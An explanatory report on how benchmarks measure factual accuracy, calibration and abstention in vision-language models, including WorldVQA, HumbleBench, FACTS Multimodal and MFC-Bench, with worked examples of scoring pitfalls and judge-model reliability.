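Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them and gets 30 of those right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 90 − 50 = 40 points. It assigns 40% confidence to the other 40 and gets 12 right, so the gap is 40 − 30 = 10 points. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 points.

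On WorldVQA, every model was overconfident. Kimi K2.5 was the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 37.9%. Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of at least 95% in more than 85% of cases. If its accuracy was close to the 47.4% it scored in the main test, at most about 56% of those answers were correct, even if they include every correct answer it gave. GPT-5.1 was the only model that made real use of low confidence scores, although its calibration error was slightly higher than Kimi's.

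A model can have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence is not useful. If it is right 47% of the time and always states 47% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but the confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to trust. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) therefore argues for using AUROC instead when stated confidence hardly varies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always states 47% would score 50%, the same as if its confidence were random.

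Training can reduce the error. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a drop from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL models. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested the same method and found that the stated confidence did not follow the model's reasoning any more closely than before. The connection was weakest for reasoning about the image. A model can apparently learn to state lower confidence without getting better at noticing when it has misread an image.

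Testers can also measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Wei and colleagues asked a model each SimpleQA question 100 times and compared how often it gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the two figures roughly matched. This method requires 100 times as many answers as asking each question once.

### How a judge model grades a short answer

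In most short-answer benchmarks, a judge model receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, along with written rules and examples, and assigns one of the three grades. WorldVQA uses gpt-oss-120b, an open, text-only OpenAI model, so it grades without the picture. SimpleVQA uses GPT-4o, which also helped write the questions and is one of the models tested.

The judge has to ignore differences that don't matter. Under SimpleVQA's instructions, it accepts "Malia and Sasha" for the full names of Barack Obama's daughters and allows different translations of a name, but rejects an answer that adds a third daughter. For a bridge 3518.17 metres long, "3518" is correct and "3520" is incorrect, while "approximately 3500 meters" counts as not attempted, so a vaguer answer can avoid the penalty for a wrong one.

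WorldVQA and SimpleVQA treat overly general answers differently. WorldVQA's judge marks "a dog" as incorrect when the reference is a breed. Under SimpleVQA's rules, the same reply would probably count as not attempted, since it lacks the key information but doesn't contradict the reference.

This difference affects the summary scores. Suppose a model names the correct breed for 40 of 100 dogs, names the wrong breed for 40 and answers "a dog" for the other 20. Its correct-given-attempted score is 40% under WorldVQA's rules and 50% under SimpleVQA's. These scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks, even when they have the same name.

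WorldVQA's judge also accepts answers that are more specific than the reference. In an example from its instructions, the reference is "High winds" and the judge should mark an answer suggesting a tornado or a hurricane as correct. But a judge that can't see the picture can't check whether it shows a tornado. If the reference were "terrier", a model could name the wrong breed of terrier and still get credit.

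To check the judge, Zhou and colleagues compared 160 randomly chosen gradings with human decisions and found three disagreements, or 1.9%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.4% (95% confidence interval). On the 3,000 questions that count towards the overall score, that would mean roughly 20 to 160 disagreements per model. By comparison, Gemini 3 Pro leads Kimi K2.5 by about 33 questions.

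Grading errors that affect all models equally would leave the ranking unchanged. The audit is too small to show whether the errors are equal across models, because 160 gradings divided evenly among 16 models would be only ten each.

Wei and colleagues read 300 of their judge's gradings, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two. Even such a low error rate can matter. In another of their checks, a person answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the judge marked 56 of the answers as incorrect, but 15 of those were right. These mistakes affected only 1.5% of the answers but made up more than a quarter of the apparent errors. As models approach perfect scores, the judge's mistakes may account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

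### Questions selected because models fail them

Developers often remove questions that are easy for current models so that a benchmark stays useful for longer. SimpleVQA and WorldVQA both dropped the questions that every model in a small panel had answered correctly, and WorldVQA also removed some of the other easy ones. In the finished WorldVQA, 28% of the questions are ones that none of the five models in its panel could answer.

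Suppose a model can name 700 of 1,000 entities, or 70%. If the developers remove 400 that every model in their panel, including this one, can name, it scores 300 out of 600, or 50%. If they then remove another 100 easy entities that it can also name, it scores 200 out of 500, or 40%. Its score has fallen by 30 points, although the model has not changed.

WorldVQA scores are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but because of the difficulty filter, Gemini 3 Pro's 47.4% is not an estimate of the share of entities it can name. It would not be one even without the filter, because the annotators deliberately chose a mix of common and rare entities instead of drawing a random sample.

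The filter can slightly distort these comparisons too. Every model in the panel answered all the removed questions correctly, so it loses credit for all of them. A model outside the panel would have missed some, so it loses less. In the example above, an equally good outside model might have known only 380 of the 400 entities that the developers removed first. It would have 320 correct answers out of the remaining 600, or 53%, compared with 50% for the panel model.

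SimpleVQA's panel included GPT-4o but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude leads GPT-4o by 1.3 points on the finished benchmark, or about 26 questions. GPT-4o would have been ahead if the 1,108 removed questions had been included and Claude had missed more than 26 of them (2.4%).

Difficulty filters also make models look more overconfident. A model that states 90% confidence on every question and answers 90 of 100 correctly is perfectly calibrated on average. If the benchmark's developers remove 80 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls to 50% (10 of 20) and its calibration error rises to 40 points. WorldVQA's high calibration errors partly reflect its selection of questions, but that selection cannot explain why Gemini 3 Pro so rarely expressed doubt about mostly difficult questions.

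### HumbleBench: rejecting every option

Some benchmarks test directly whether a model will decline to answer. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumbleBench, which has 22,831 multiple-choice questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The last of the five options is always "None of the above", which is correct for 14.6% of the questions.

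The table gives results for five of the 27 models, in per cent. The last column shows how often a model chose "None of the above" when one of the other options was right.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when another option is right | Accuracy when "None of the above" is right | False "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3 | 81.6 | 51.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.0 | 83.0 | 34.6 | 1.6 |
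| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 74.1 | 78.6 | 47.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 38.4 | 3.1 |
| Cambrian-8B | 55.6 | 53.9 | 65.3 | 28.6 |

Overall accuracy reflects little of what HumbleBench is meant to measure. A model that never chose "None of the above" could still score 85.4%, more than any model in the study. Tong and colleagues therefore also report a "humility score", which averages a model's accuracy on questions where "None of the above" is right with the share of other questions on which it avoids that option. Gemini 3 Flash gets (51.8 + 95.3) / 2 = 73.6%. A model that always or never chooses "None of the above" gets 50%.

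Instructing 20 open models to choose "None of the above" when the visual evidence was insufficient made them choose it more often, whether or not it was correct. They chose it on 37.4% of the questions where it was correct, up from 25.7%, and on 11.2% of those where it was wrong, up from 5.2%. Their ability to distinguish the two kinds of question, measured separately from their overall tendency to pick that option, did not improve.

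The researchers also replaced the pictures with random noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then chose "None of the above" 90.5% of the time, compared with 32.3% on ordinary questions where that option was right. The model is evidently much better at detecting that a picture contains nothing than at rejecting a similar but wrong answer, such as "sandwich" for a loaf of bread.

Five people answered some of the questions. When "None of the above" was correct, they chose it 67.5% of the time (27 of 40 answers), compared with 52.5% (21 of 40) for Gemini 3 Flash. The human advantage is plausible but not precisely measured, because each person saw only eight such questions and some of the questions were the same for all five.

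In a test where "None of the above" was always right, Tong and colleagues first reported an accuracy of 0.06% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, then revised it to 55.08% in a later version of the paper. A change that large probably comes from how the researchers collected or read the model's replies. An accuracy close to zero on a multiple-choice test is a good reason to check the raw output.

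HumbleBench measures faithfulness to the image, not factuality, because its annotators removed questions that required outside knowledge. A model could do well on it and still make up facts, such as the name of the architect of a church in a photo.

### MoHoBench: questions without an answer

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,158 open-ended questions that can't be answered from the accompanying picture. Some require missing context, such as whether a shop's visitors are mostly locals or tourists. Others contain a false premise, refer to something too vaguely ("the thing behind them") or ask for a subjective judgement.

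The 28 models declined to answer 21.3% of the questions on average, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B. The average is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer, and all five are among the 28 tested. It therefore does not show how often models would refuse unanswerable questions in general.

Subjective questions make up a third of MoHoBench, and most models rarely refused to answer them. One asks whether a photograph of elephants evokes a sense of "the interconnectedness of all living beings". MoHoBench counts a reply that offers an opinion on this as a failure of honesty, even though the model has not invented a fact.

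A model can also get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, since none of the questions has an answer. One form of training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 28.9% to 98.9%, while the quality of its explanations for refusing fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's MMMU score barely changed (50.9% before, 49.8% after). But MMMU consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, so it is a weak test of whether the model now refuses ordinary open-ended questions it could answer.

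*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) addresses this by turning answerable questions into unanswerable ones. The three leading models it tested rarely declined under ordinary instructions, and even simple rules based on their confidence did better. The models did decline when the image or text they needed was missing, but when the evidence was blurred or contradictory, they tended to try to interpret it.

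MM-UPD, another benchmark with paired questions, uses a stricter score. *Dr. No* (2026) explains that a model gets credit under "dual accuracy" only if it answers the solvable question correctly and declines the unsolvable one. A model that always refuses or never refuses therefore scores zero.

The same method would work for factual questions. A tester could show a model the Munich Olympic Stadium and ask what year it hosted the men's World Cup final, then ask the same question about the Allianz Arena, which has never hosted one. To get credit, the model would have to answer 1974 for the Olympic Stadium and reject the premise for the Allianz Arena.

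## Scoring long answers fact by fact: FACTS Multimodal

Someone who shows an assistant a photograph of the Munich Olympic Stadium and asks about the World Cup final will often get a paragraph in reply. It may give the right year but name the wrong architect. Under SimpleQA's grading rules, a reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, so the mistake about the architect would not lower the model's score.

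Longer answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and an answer with twenty is entirely correct about 36% of the time. Real claims are not independent, because a model that misidentifies a building will probably get several facts about it wrong.

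*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors in image descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 pictures in about 200 words each, and annotators corrected whatever did not match the picture. About 63% of the descriptions had at least one error, with the share ranging from 26% for nature photographs to 90% for film posters. The researchers chose pictures likely to cause errors, so the share would probably be lower for a user's own photographs.

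### Two verdicts on each response

FACTS Multimodal, part of the FACTS suite that Cheng and colleagues released in December 2025, scores whole responses. It has 711 public questions and 811 private ones. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data science platform Kaggle holds the private questions and runs the tests. Kaggle belongs to Google, whose models lead the ranking.

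For each question, human annotators wrote a rubric, which is a list of facts relevant to the answer. They marked a fact as essential if a satisfactory answer needs it and as non-essential if it only adds context. A judge model compares the response with the rubric and gives two verdicts:

- The coverage verdict says whether the response includes the essential facts.
- The no-contradiction verdict says whether the response avoids contradicting the rubric (including its non-essential facts), common knowledge and the picture.

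A response counts as accurate only if it passes both the coverage and no-contradiction verdicts. Otherwise, a model could do well by saying very little, which avoids contradictions, or by listing every plausible fact, which improves coverage.

For coverage, the judge calculates the share of essential facts that the response contains. Cheng and colleagues then convert that share to a yes or no with a threshold of 50%, so a response can apparently pass with only three of four facts that annotators marked as essential.

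The question about the Mexican locomotive asks what it is and in what year it was introduced. The essential facts are that it is number 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California railway and that it was introduced in 1949. The response names the locomotive correctly but fails because it doesn't give 1949. Instead, it dates the model line to 1939, the construction of this locomotive to 1945 and its sale to the Mexican railway to 1964.

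The reference answer is open to doubt, however. "Introduced" could refer to the model, to this particular locomotive or to its service in Mexico, and the response gives a date for each. The response also identifies the locomotive as an EMD FT, a type that General Motors stopped making in 1945. If the identification is correct, the locomotive cannot have been built in 1949. The question would probably not have met SimpleQA's requirement for a single answer that nobody can reasonably dispute.

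Another task asks for a description of a mural by the artist Kay Rosen, which shows the letters A to I with the last two in yellow to spell "HI". The response covers all four essential facts but places the artist's signature in small white text in the corner of the mural. The rubric lists, as a non-essential fact, that her name appears in black below the mural. The response fails solely because of this contradiction and gets the same score as one that misread the letters.

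In one example, a response misidentifies a butterfly in a picture, and that mistake leads to others. The only essential fact is the genus, *Racta*. The response correctly places the butterfly in the skipper family but gives the genus as *Thymelicus*. It then suggests two species of that genus and gives their range as Europe and parts of the Middle East, although the pictured butterfly comes from South and Central America. A test that asked only for the genus would have recorded just one of these errors.

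### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

The table gives results, as percentages of responses, for six of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The last two columns are calculated from the other three. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage verdict on 67.7% of questions and both verdicts on 46.9%, so 20.8% of its responses covered the essential facts but contradicted something.

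| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | No contradiction | Failed only for a contradiction | Failed only for missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 20.8 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 22.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 15.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 17.3 | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2 | 62.1 | 51.1 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| Grok 4 | 25.7 | 57.8 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 6.3 |

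The order of the top three is uncertain. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of about 3.6 points either way, which is more than the whole 2.8-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. These intervals look wide, since simple sampling error on 1,522 questions would be about 2.5 points either way, but even with that smaller margin the gap could be due to chance.

The models differ more clearly in how they fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage is about eight points higher than GPT-5's, but GPT-5 avoids contradictions about six points more often. When only one verdict failed, Gemini had usually said something false, while GPT-5 had more often left something out. Longer responses would produce Gemini's pattern, because each extra sentence can add an essential fact or a mistake.

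As with short answers, accuracy counts a false statement and a missing one as equal failures, although the false one can do more harm. Grok 4's coverage is only two points below GPT-5's, but the judge found a contradiction in 68% of Grok 4's responses.

### Comparison with a text-only memory test

The same suite includes FACTS Parametric, 2,104 text questions that models have to answer from memory. One question is who played harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Wikipedia supports every answer, and Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed.

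Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on this test, and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.2%. Google DeepMind describes this as a 35% reduction in errors. On FACTS Multimodal, the newer model scored 0.8 points lower than the older one, a difference within the margin of error.

Other models show the same weak connection between the two tests:

| Model | FACTS Multimodal | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
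| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5% | 16.0% |

GPT-5 mini trails GPT-5 by 40 points on the text questions, which test memory, but by less than three on the image questions. Much of the 40-point gap arises because GPT-5 mini did not attempt 67.6% of the text questions. When it did attempt one, it was right 49.6% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-5. Grok 4 has the third-best text score of the 15 models and the second-worst image score. Across all 15, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.53, so differences in text scores account for a little over a quarter of the variation in image scores.

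A likely reason is that FACTS Multimodal includes detailed descriptions, charts and graphs, and reasoning about scenes, as well as questions that require world knowledge. Describing the mural, for example, requires accurate perception but no knowledge of art. When a question does require an outside fact, that fact may also be easier to recall than those in FACTS Parametric, which the researchers selected for difficulty.

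A score on FACTS Multimodal therefore combines faithfulness to the picture with factual knowledge. A tester could use the rubrics to separate the two by marking each essential fact in the 711 public questions as visible in the picture or not, then reporting coverage for each group. The yellow letters would count as visible, and the year of the locomotive would not.

The suite's other two tests cover web search and answers based on a supplied document. The best score on FACTS Multimodal is 46.9%, at least 27 points below the best score on each of the other three tests. A single wrong detail can fail a long response on FACTS Multimodal, while FACTS Parametric and the search test require only one short answer, so the gap doesn't show that models are worse at facts about images than at other facts.

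Scores had not risen by the spring of 2026. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that follows leaderboards, listed Gemini 2.5 Pro first of 21 models on the multimodal test on 25 March, with 46.86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on memory (78.93%) and search (85.56%) and had the highest average over the four tests, at 67.71%, slightly below the 68.8% that Cheng and colleagues had reported for Gemini 3 Pro.

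These rankings need checking against Kaggle's own page. One day later, The Aggregate Digest named Gemini 2.5 Pro the leader on memory with 63.21%, well below the score it had just reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The entries also predate the leading models of late 2026.

### How well the judge agrees with people

Cheng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators. The annotators marked each essential fact as present or absent in a response to assess coverage, and checked the response sentence by sentence for contradictions. The table shows the results as percentages.

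| Measure | Coverage | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of "fail" verdicts | 64.6 | 63.4 |
| Recall of "fail" verdicts | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Precision of "pass" verdicts | 82.4 | 90.7 |
| Recall of "pass" verdicts | 64.2 | 82.3 |
| Macro F1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |

Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's verdicts of that kind that the judge matched. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For reported contradictions, F1 is 2 × 63.4 × 78.3 / (63.4 + 78.3) = 70.1. For "pass" verdicts it is 86.3, and macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 78.2.

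In more than a third of the cases where the judge reported a contradiction, people had found none (a precision of 63.4%). The judge also missed about a fifth of the contradictions that people found. The four percentages for each verdict show that the judge was stricter than people overall. It reported contradictions in about 35% of cases, compared with 28% for people, and accepted the coverage of 44% of responses, compared with 56% for people. Both differences lower a model's accuracy score, so the published scores are probably too low.

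The judge and the annotators disagreed on about 19% of the contradiction verdicts and 28% of the coverage verdicts. The judge for WorldVQA disagreed with people on 1.9% of the short answers it graded. Deciding whether a paragraph conveys or contradicts a fact is harder than matching a name, and some of the disagreement may come from annotators' mistakes.

These figures cannot be used to correct the leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.4% for coverage, which would be impossible if the judge had passed only 64.2% of the leaderboard responses with adequate coverage. The judge must therefore have been more reliable on the leaderboard's responses than on those in the check, at least for coverage. Like the figures for WorldVQA's judge, these also don't show whether errors were equally common for every model.

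### Checking claims against the picture

Rubrics take people a long time to write. An older method needs none. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, score a response in three steps:

1. A language model separates the parts that describe the picture from those that comment on it or draw on outside knowledge.
2. It breaks the descriptive parts into atomic facts, each stating one thing, such as that an object exists, what colour it is or where it stands.
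3. A model that can see the picture decides whether the picture supports each fact.

The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of facts checked. In the paper's example, a man irons clothes on the back of a moving car. One response yields five atomic facts, all true, and scores 100%. Another says he is standing on the front of the car, so only four of its five facts are true and it scores 80%.

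FaithScore correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of faithfulness, compared with at most about 0.20 for the older measures in the study. The models' scores generally fell as their answers named more objects. InstructBLIP scored 0.895 on answers that named one object and 0.662 on those that named ten.

LLaVA-1.5 checked the facts and judged 85% of them correctly. It was also one of the six models tested, and it had the highest overall score on open-ended questions. It may deserve that ranking, but a model that misjudges a picture when writing an answer could easily misjudge it the same way when checking one.

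FaithScore also has no equivalent of the coverage verdict, so the response "There is a car" would score 100%. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average length of a model's answers next to its score. The method deliberately skips outside knowledge, so it cannot determine whether a locomotive dates from 1945 or 1949.

A 2025 benchmark called PROVE measures completeness as well. Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify*, started with about 5,000 photographs that had detailed human-written captions. From each caption they obtained a scene graph, which lists the things in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers, each with a short program that looks up the answer in the graph. The researchers discarded a question if its program failed or returned a different answer. After further filtering, 10,600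 questions remained, and human reviewers judged 98.2% of the answers in a sample to be correct.

To score a response, software turns it into a graph too:

helpfulness = facts of the reference answer found in the response / facts in the reference answer

truthfulness = facts in the response supported by the caption or picture / facts in the response

Helpfulness excludes anything the question already states. The two measures correspond roughly to the coverage and no-contradiction criteria in FACTS, but they give partial credit where FACTS gives none.

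The detailed captions address one cause of false alarms. For example, a model asked how many puppies are in a picture might reply that there are four labradoodle puppies. A judge with only a brief caption about "four puppies" can't confirm the breed and may lower the score for a correct detail. PROVE gives the reply full marks because its scene graph includes the breed.

Helpfulness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.1 across models, so more helpful models were not consistently more or less truthful. GPT-4o had the highest helpfulness of 12 models (57.9) and a truthfulness of 85.7. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much weaker model, was less helpful (50.5) but slightly more truthful (87.3). Prabhu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two qualities, but a general trade-off would produce a negative correlation.

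The truthfulness scores are also hard to tell apart, because they range only from 82.2 to 87.3 and the measure overestimates truthfulness by 11% on average. Correlation with human ratings was 0.57 for truthfulness and 0.81 for helpfulness, compared with 0.32 and 0.58 for the best of the other judge models tested.

Measuring similarity can be a poor way to check exact details. Shown a picture of a pocket watch that reads 8:30, GPT-4o gave the time as about 10:10. A short-answer judge would have marked this reply wrong, but the paper reports a helpfulness score of 73.7 for it, evidently because two sentences about a watch can closely resemble each other even when they give different times.

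### Asking models to find the errors

*DetailVerifyBench* tests how well models check image descriptions for errors. Wang and colleagues gave models the pictures and Gemini 3 Pro's original descriptions, and told them to copy each description and mark the wrong words. They compared these marks with the words that the annotators had corrected.

Even the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, had an F1 of only 0.13, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.12. On average, only about 16% of the words Gemini marked as errors were wrong, and it found about 12% of the wrong words. Models found misread text most easily and usually missed wrong statements about where things were.

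The researchers also made a version with artificial errors, which one model inserted into the corrected descriptions. To remove errors that could be found from the text alone, they had another model look for them without the picture, discarded those it caught, and repeated the process. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's F1 rose to 0.66 on this version, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.07 to 0.45.

Strict marking of individual words can't explain the difference, because it applied to both versions. Real errors may be harder to find because they come from expectations that many models share. One description of a Mac screen mentioned a Safari browser icon in the row of icons where it usually appears. The icon wasn't in the picture, and most of the models failed to notice. The two versions ranked the models in a similar order (a correlation of 0.86), so artificial errors are an easy way to compare checkers.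 But scores on artificial errors greatly overestimate how many real errors a checker would catch.

The judge for FACTS Multimodal has an easier task because it can compare a response with a rubric and only has to decide whether the response contains a contradiction, without marking the exact words. But a long response usually includes details that no rubric lists, and the judge has to check those using the picture and its own knowledge. Rubric writers can help by recording more of what the picture shows, even details that seem unimportant. In the mural example, the judge could cite the annotator's note on the artist's name when it rejected the white signature.

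## Judging whether an image and a claim are true: MFC-Bench

Multimodal fact-checking means deciding whether to believe a claim that somebody else has attached to an image. *MFC-Bench* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 35,000 pairs of an image and a caption or claim. For each pair, the model reads a short description of the task and a question, then has to answer yes or no. It cannot search, so any outside fact it uses has to come from its weights.

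### What the 35,000 items contain

The benchmark has three tasks, which follow the stages of a verdict set out in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (2023), a survey of the field. The manipulation task is by far the largest, with 31,000 items. The model has to determine whether someone has altered the image or the text. The task covers seven kinds of alteration, and the counts in this table include unaltered pairs for comparison.

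| Alteration | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped face | 6,000 | A different face replaces David Beckham's |
| Changed expression | 6,000 | The American envoy Todd Stern smiles, while the caption describes him angrily rejecting a suggestion |
| New background | 3,000 | Hillary Clinton speaks at a town hall meeting, but with open sky behind her |
| Generated image | 10,000 | An image generator redraws a photograph of someone giving a speech |
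| Photoshop | 2,000 | A squirrel fights the wizard Gandalf |
| Replaced place or time | 2,000 | The caption moves Justin Trudeau from Saint John in Canada to the Tower of London |
| Changed tone | 2,000 | A neutral caption about a man who needs a licence for his rabbit becomes an indignant one |

In the out-of-context task, the model has to say whether a genuine picture and a genuine caption belong together. Half of the 2,000 pairs are mismatched. In one mismatched pair, the caption fits a photograph of a girl holding a sign in support of Donald Trump, but the picture shows a protest by Muslims. The pairs come from *NewsCLIPpings* (2021), whose software searches news photographs for one that resembles the original but belongs to a different story. The news comes from the Guardian, the BBC, the Washington Post and USA Today, according to *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context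 News Detection* (2025).

The veracity task, also with 2,000 items, tests whether a model can judge from an image if a claim is true. The items come from Mocheg, a dataset introduced in *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022), which contains 15,601 claims with paragraphs and pictures as evidence. For example, a picture of an elephant being friendly to a person counts as support for the claim that elephants find humans cute, the way humans find kittens cute.

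### Macro F1 and the score for always giving one answer

MFC-Bench labels every item as factual or non-factual. Its main measure is macro F1, the unweighted average of the two labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

In the veracity task, 1,531 of the 2,000 items are non-factual, so a model that calls everything non-factual has an accuracy of 76.6% without looking at the images. Its precision for that label is 76.6% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 86.7. Its F1 for the factual label is zero because it never identifies a factual item. Its macro F1, the average of the two, is 86.7 / 2 = 43.4.

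More generally, if a model always gives the same label, and that label is correct for a share *p* of the examples, its accuracy is *p* and its macro F1 is *p* / (1 + *p*). On the evenly balanced out-of-context task, such a model would have an accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of 33.3.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an accuracy of 49.9% and a macro F1 of 37.6 on the out-of-context task. Random guessing would give about 50 on both measures. To get a macro F1 of 37.6 at that accuracy, a model has to give the same answer about 95% of the time. The two scores do not show which answer Claude favored or why, and they are very weak evidence of what it knows about the news.

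The baseline for manipulation is less certain. By the paper's counts, 17,162 of the 31,000 items are unaltered, so a model that always answered "unaltered" would have an accuracy of 55.4% and a macro F1 of 35.6. But the counts for new backgrounds (1,000 unaltered and 2,000 altered) seem to be reversed. InstructBLIP, which called nearly everything manipulated, scored 33.6% on swapped faces, where a third of the items are altered. It also scored 33.6% on new backgrounds, but would have scored about 67% if the published counts were right. If those two counts are exchanged, the baseline rises to an accuracy of 58.6% and a macro F1 of 36.9.

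### Results from 2024

Wang and colleagues tested 18 models without giving them any solved examples. For comparison, three fact-checkers judged 900 items by majority vote, 100 for each kind of alteration and 100 for each of the other two tasks. The first four score columns show macro F1, and the last row uses the paper's published counts.

| | Manipulation | Out of context | Veracity | Overall F1 | Overall accuracy |
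|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.6 | 73.5 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 84.8 | 63.0 | 69.4 | 67.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.6 | 80.1 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.6 | 80.1 | 56.6 | 66.1 | 66.1% |
| GPT-4V | 50.2 | 75.2 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.7 | 37.6 | 47.4 | 42.2 | 60.1% |
| Always the commoner label | 35.6 | 33.3 | 43.4 | 37.4 | 56.3% |

The two overall scores combine the tasks differently. Overall accuracy counts every item equally, so manipulation makes up 89% of it. Overall F1 is the mean of the three tasks' F1 scores, which for GPT-4o is (60.4 + 84.8 + 63.0) / 3 = 69.4. If a model improved by ten points on out-of-context pairs, its overall F1 would rise by 3.3 points but its overall accuracy by only 0.6. The choice of score also affects the ranking, with Qwen2-VL-7B ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro on F1 but behind it on accuracy.

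Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4V have almost the same overall accuracy, but their F1 scores are nearly 20 points apart. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often Claude gave the same answer.

The highest manipulation score in the main results is Gemini 1.5 Pro's 61.6, but a table in the appendix lists 36.6 for the same model on the same task, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. If the appendix is right, GPT-4o's 60.4 is the best result.

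GPT-4o did better than people at matching captions to pictures, by 84.8 to 73.5. The human score comes from only 100 items and has a sampling error of about four points, so the lead is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 11 points. GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the photographs with their original captions. Wang and colleagues argue that the models' modest scores make serious leakage unlikely, but they cannot rule it out for commercial models, and their argument is weakest for this task, the only one on which a model beat people.

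Asking models to reason step by step helped little and sometimes lowered scores. GPT-4o's macro F1 fell from 84.8 to 65.0 on out-of-context pairs and from 63.0 to 51.9 on veracity. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, gained about three points on manipulation and lost about three on out-of-context pairs. This was a weak test of reasoning because the prompt still ended with an instruction to answer yes or no, which a model could follow without writing any reasoning.

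Solved examples did not help either. Qwen2-VL began answering "no" to most questions, and LLaVA-NeXT copied explanations from the examples.

These results describe models that are now more than two years old, but the baselines apply to any model that takes the test.

### Spotting an edit or knowing a fact

Many of the manipulation items in MFC-Bench, which Wang and colleagues present as a test of factual accuracy, have little to do with facts about the world. The largest group consists of 10,000 real and machine-generated pictures. A model could do well on these by detecting the traces of an image generator, without knowing anything about the speaker or the event. Even full knowledge of the event may not be enough to identify a generated picture, because the caption beside it may be true.

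MFC-Bench also labels captions non-factual when GPT-4 has rewritten them to express the opposite sentiment. A caption that complains about the rules for keeping a rabbit gets this label even if it states those rules correctly.

The fact-checkers' scores suggest that some items can be solved by eye. They were right on 92% of the items with new backgrounds and 91% of those with generated images, probably because the image software of the time left visible flaws. They were right on only 63% of the swapped faces and 59% of the captions with a replaced place or time, where it helps to recognise the person or know where the event took place. GPT-4o scored 58.1% on the replaced places and times, the same score it would have got by calling every caption unaltered.

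In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4V examined a picture with a caption about Joe Biden watching Barack Obama speak, in which someone had replaced Biden's face. The model wrote that the man watching resembled Biden, found the lighting and shadows consistent, and concluded that nobody had tampered with the picture. Knowing Biden's face would have exposed the fake, but the model seems to have accepted the name in the caption.

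GPT-4V did detect the altered picture of Todd Stern, because his smile did not fit a caption that described him as angry. This required no knowledge of Stern or climate diplomacy. Under this report's definitions, it is a check of faithfulness between a text and a picture. Stern might well have smiled while turning the suggestion down, so the mismatch does not prove that the picture was altered.

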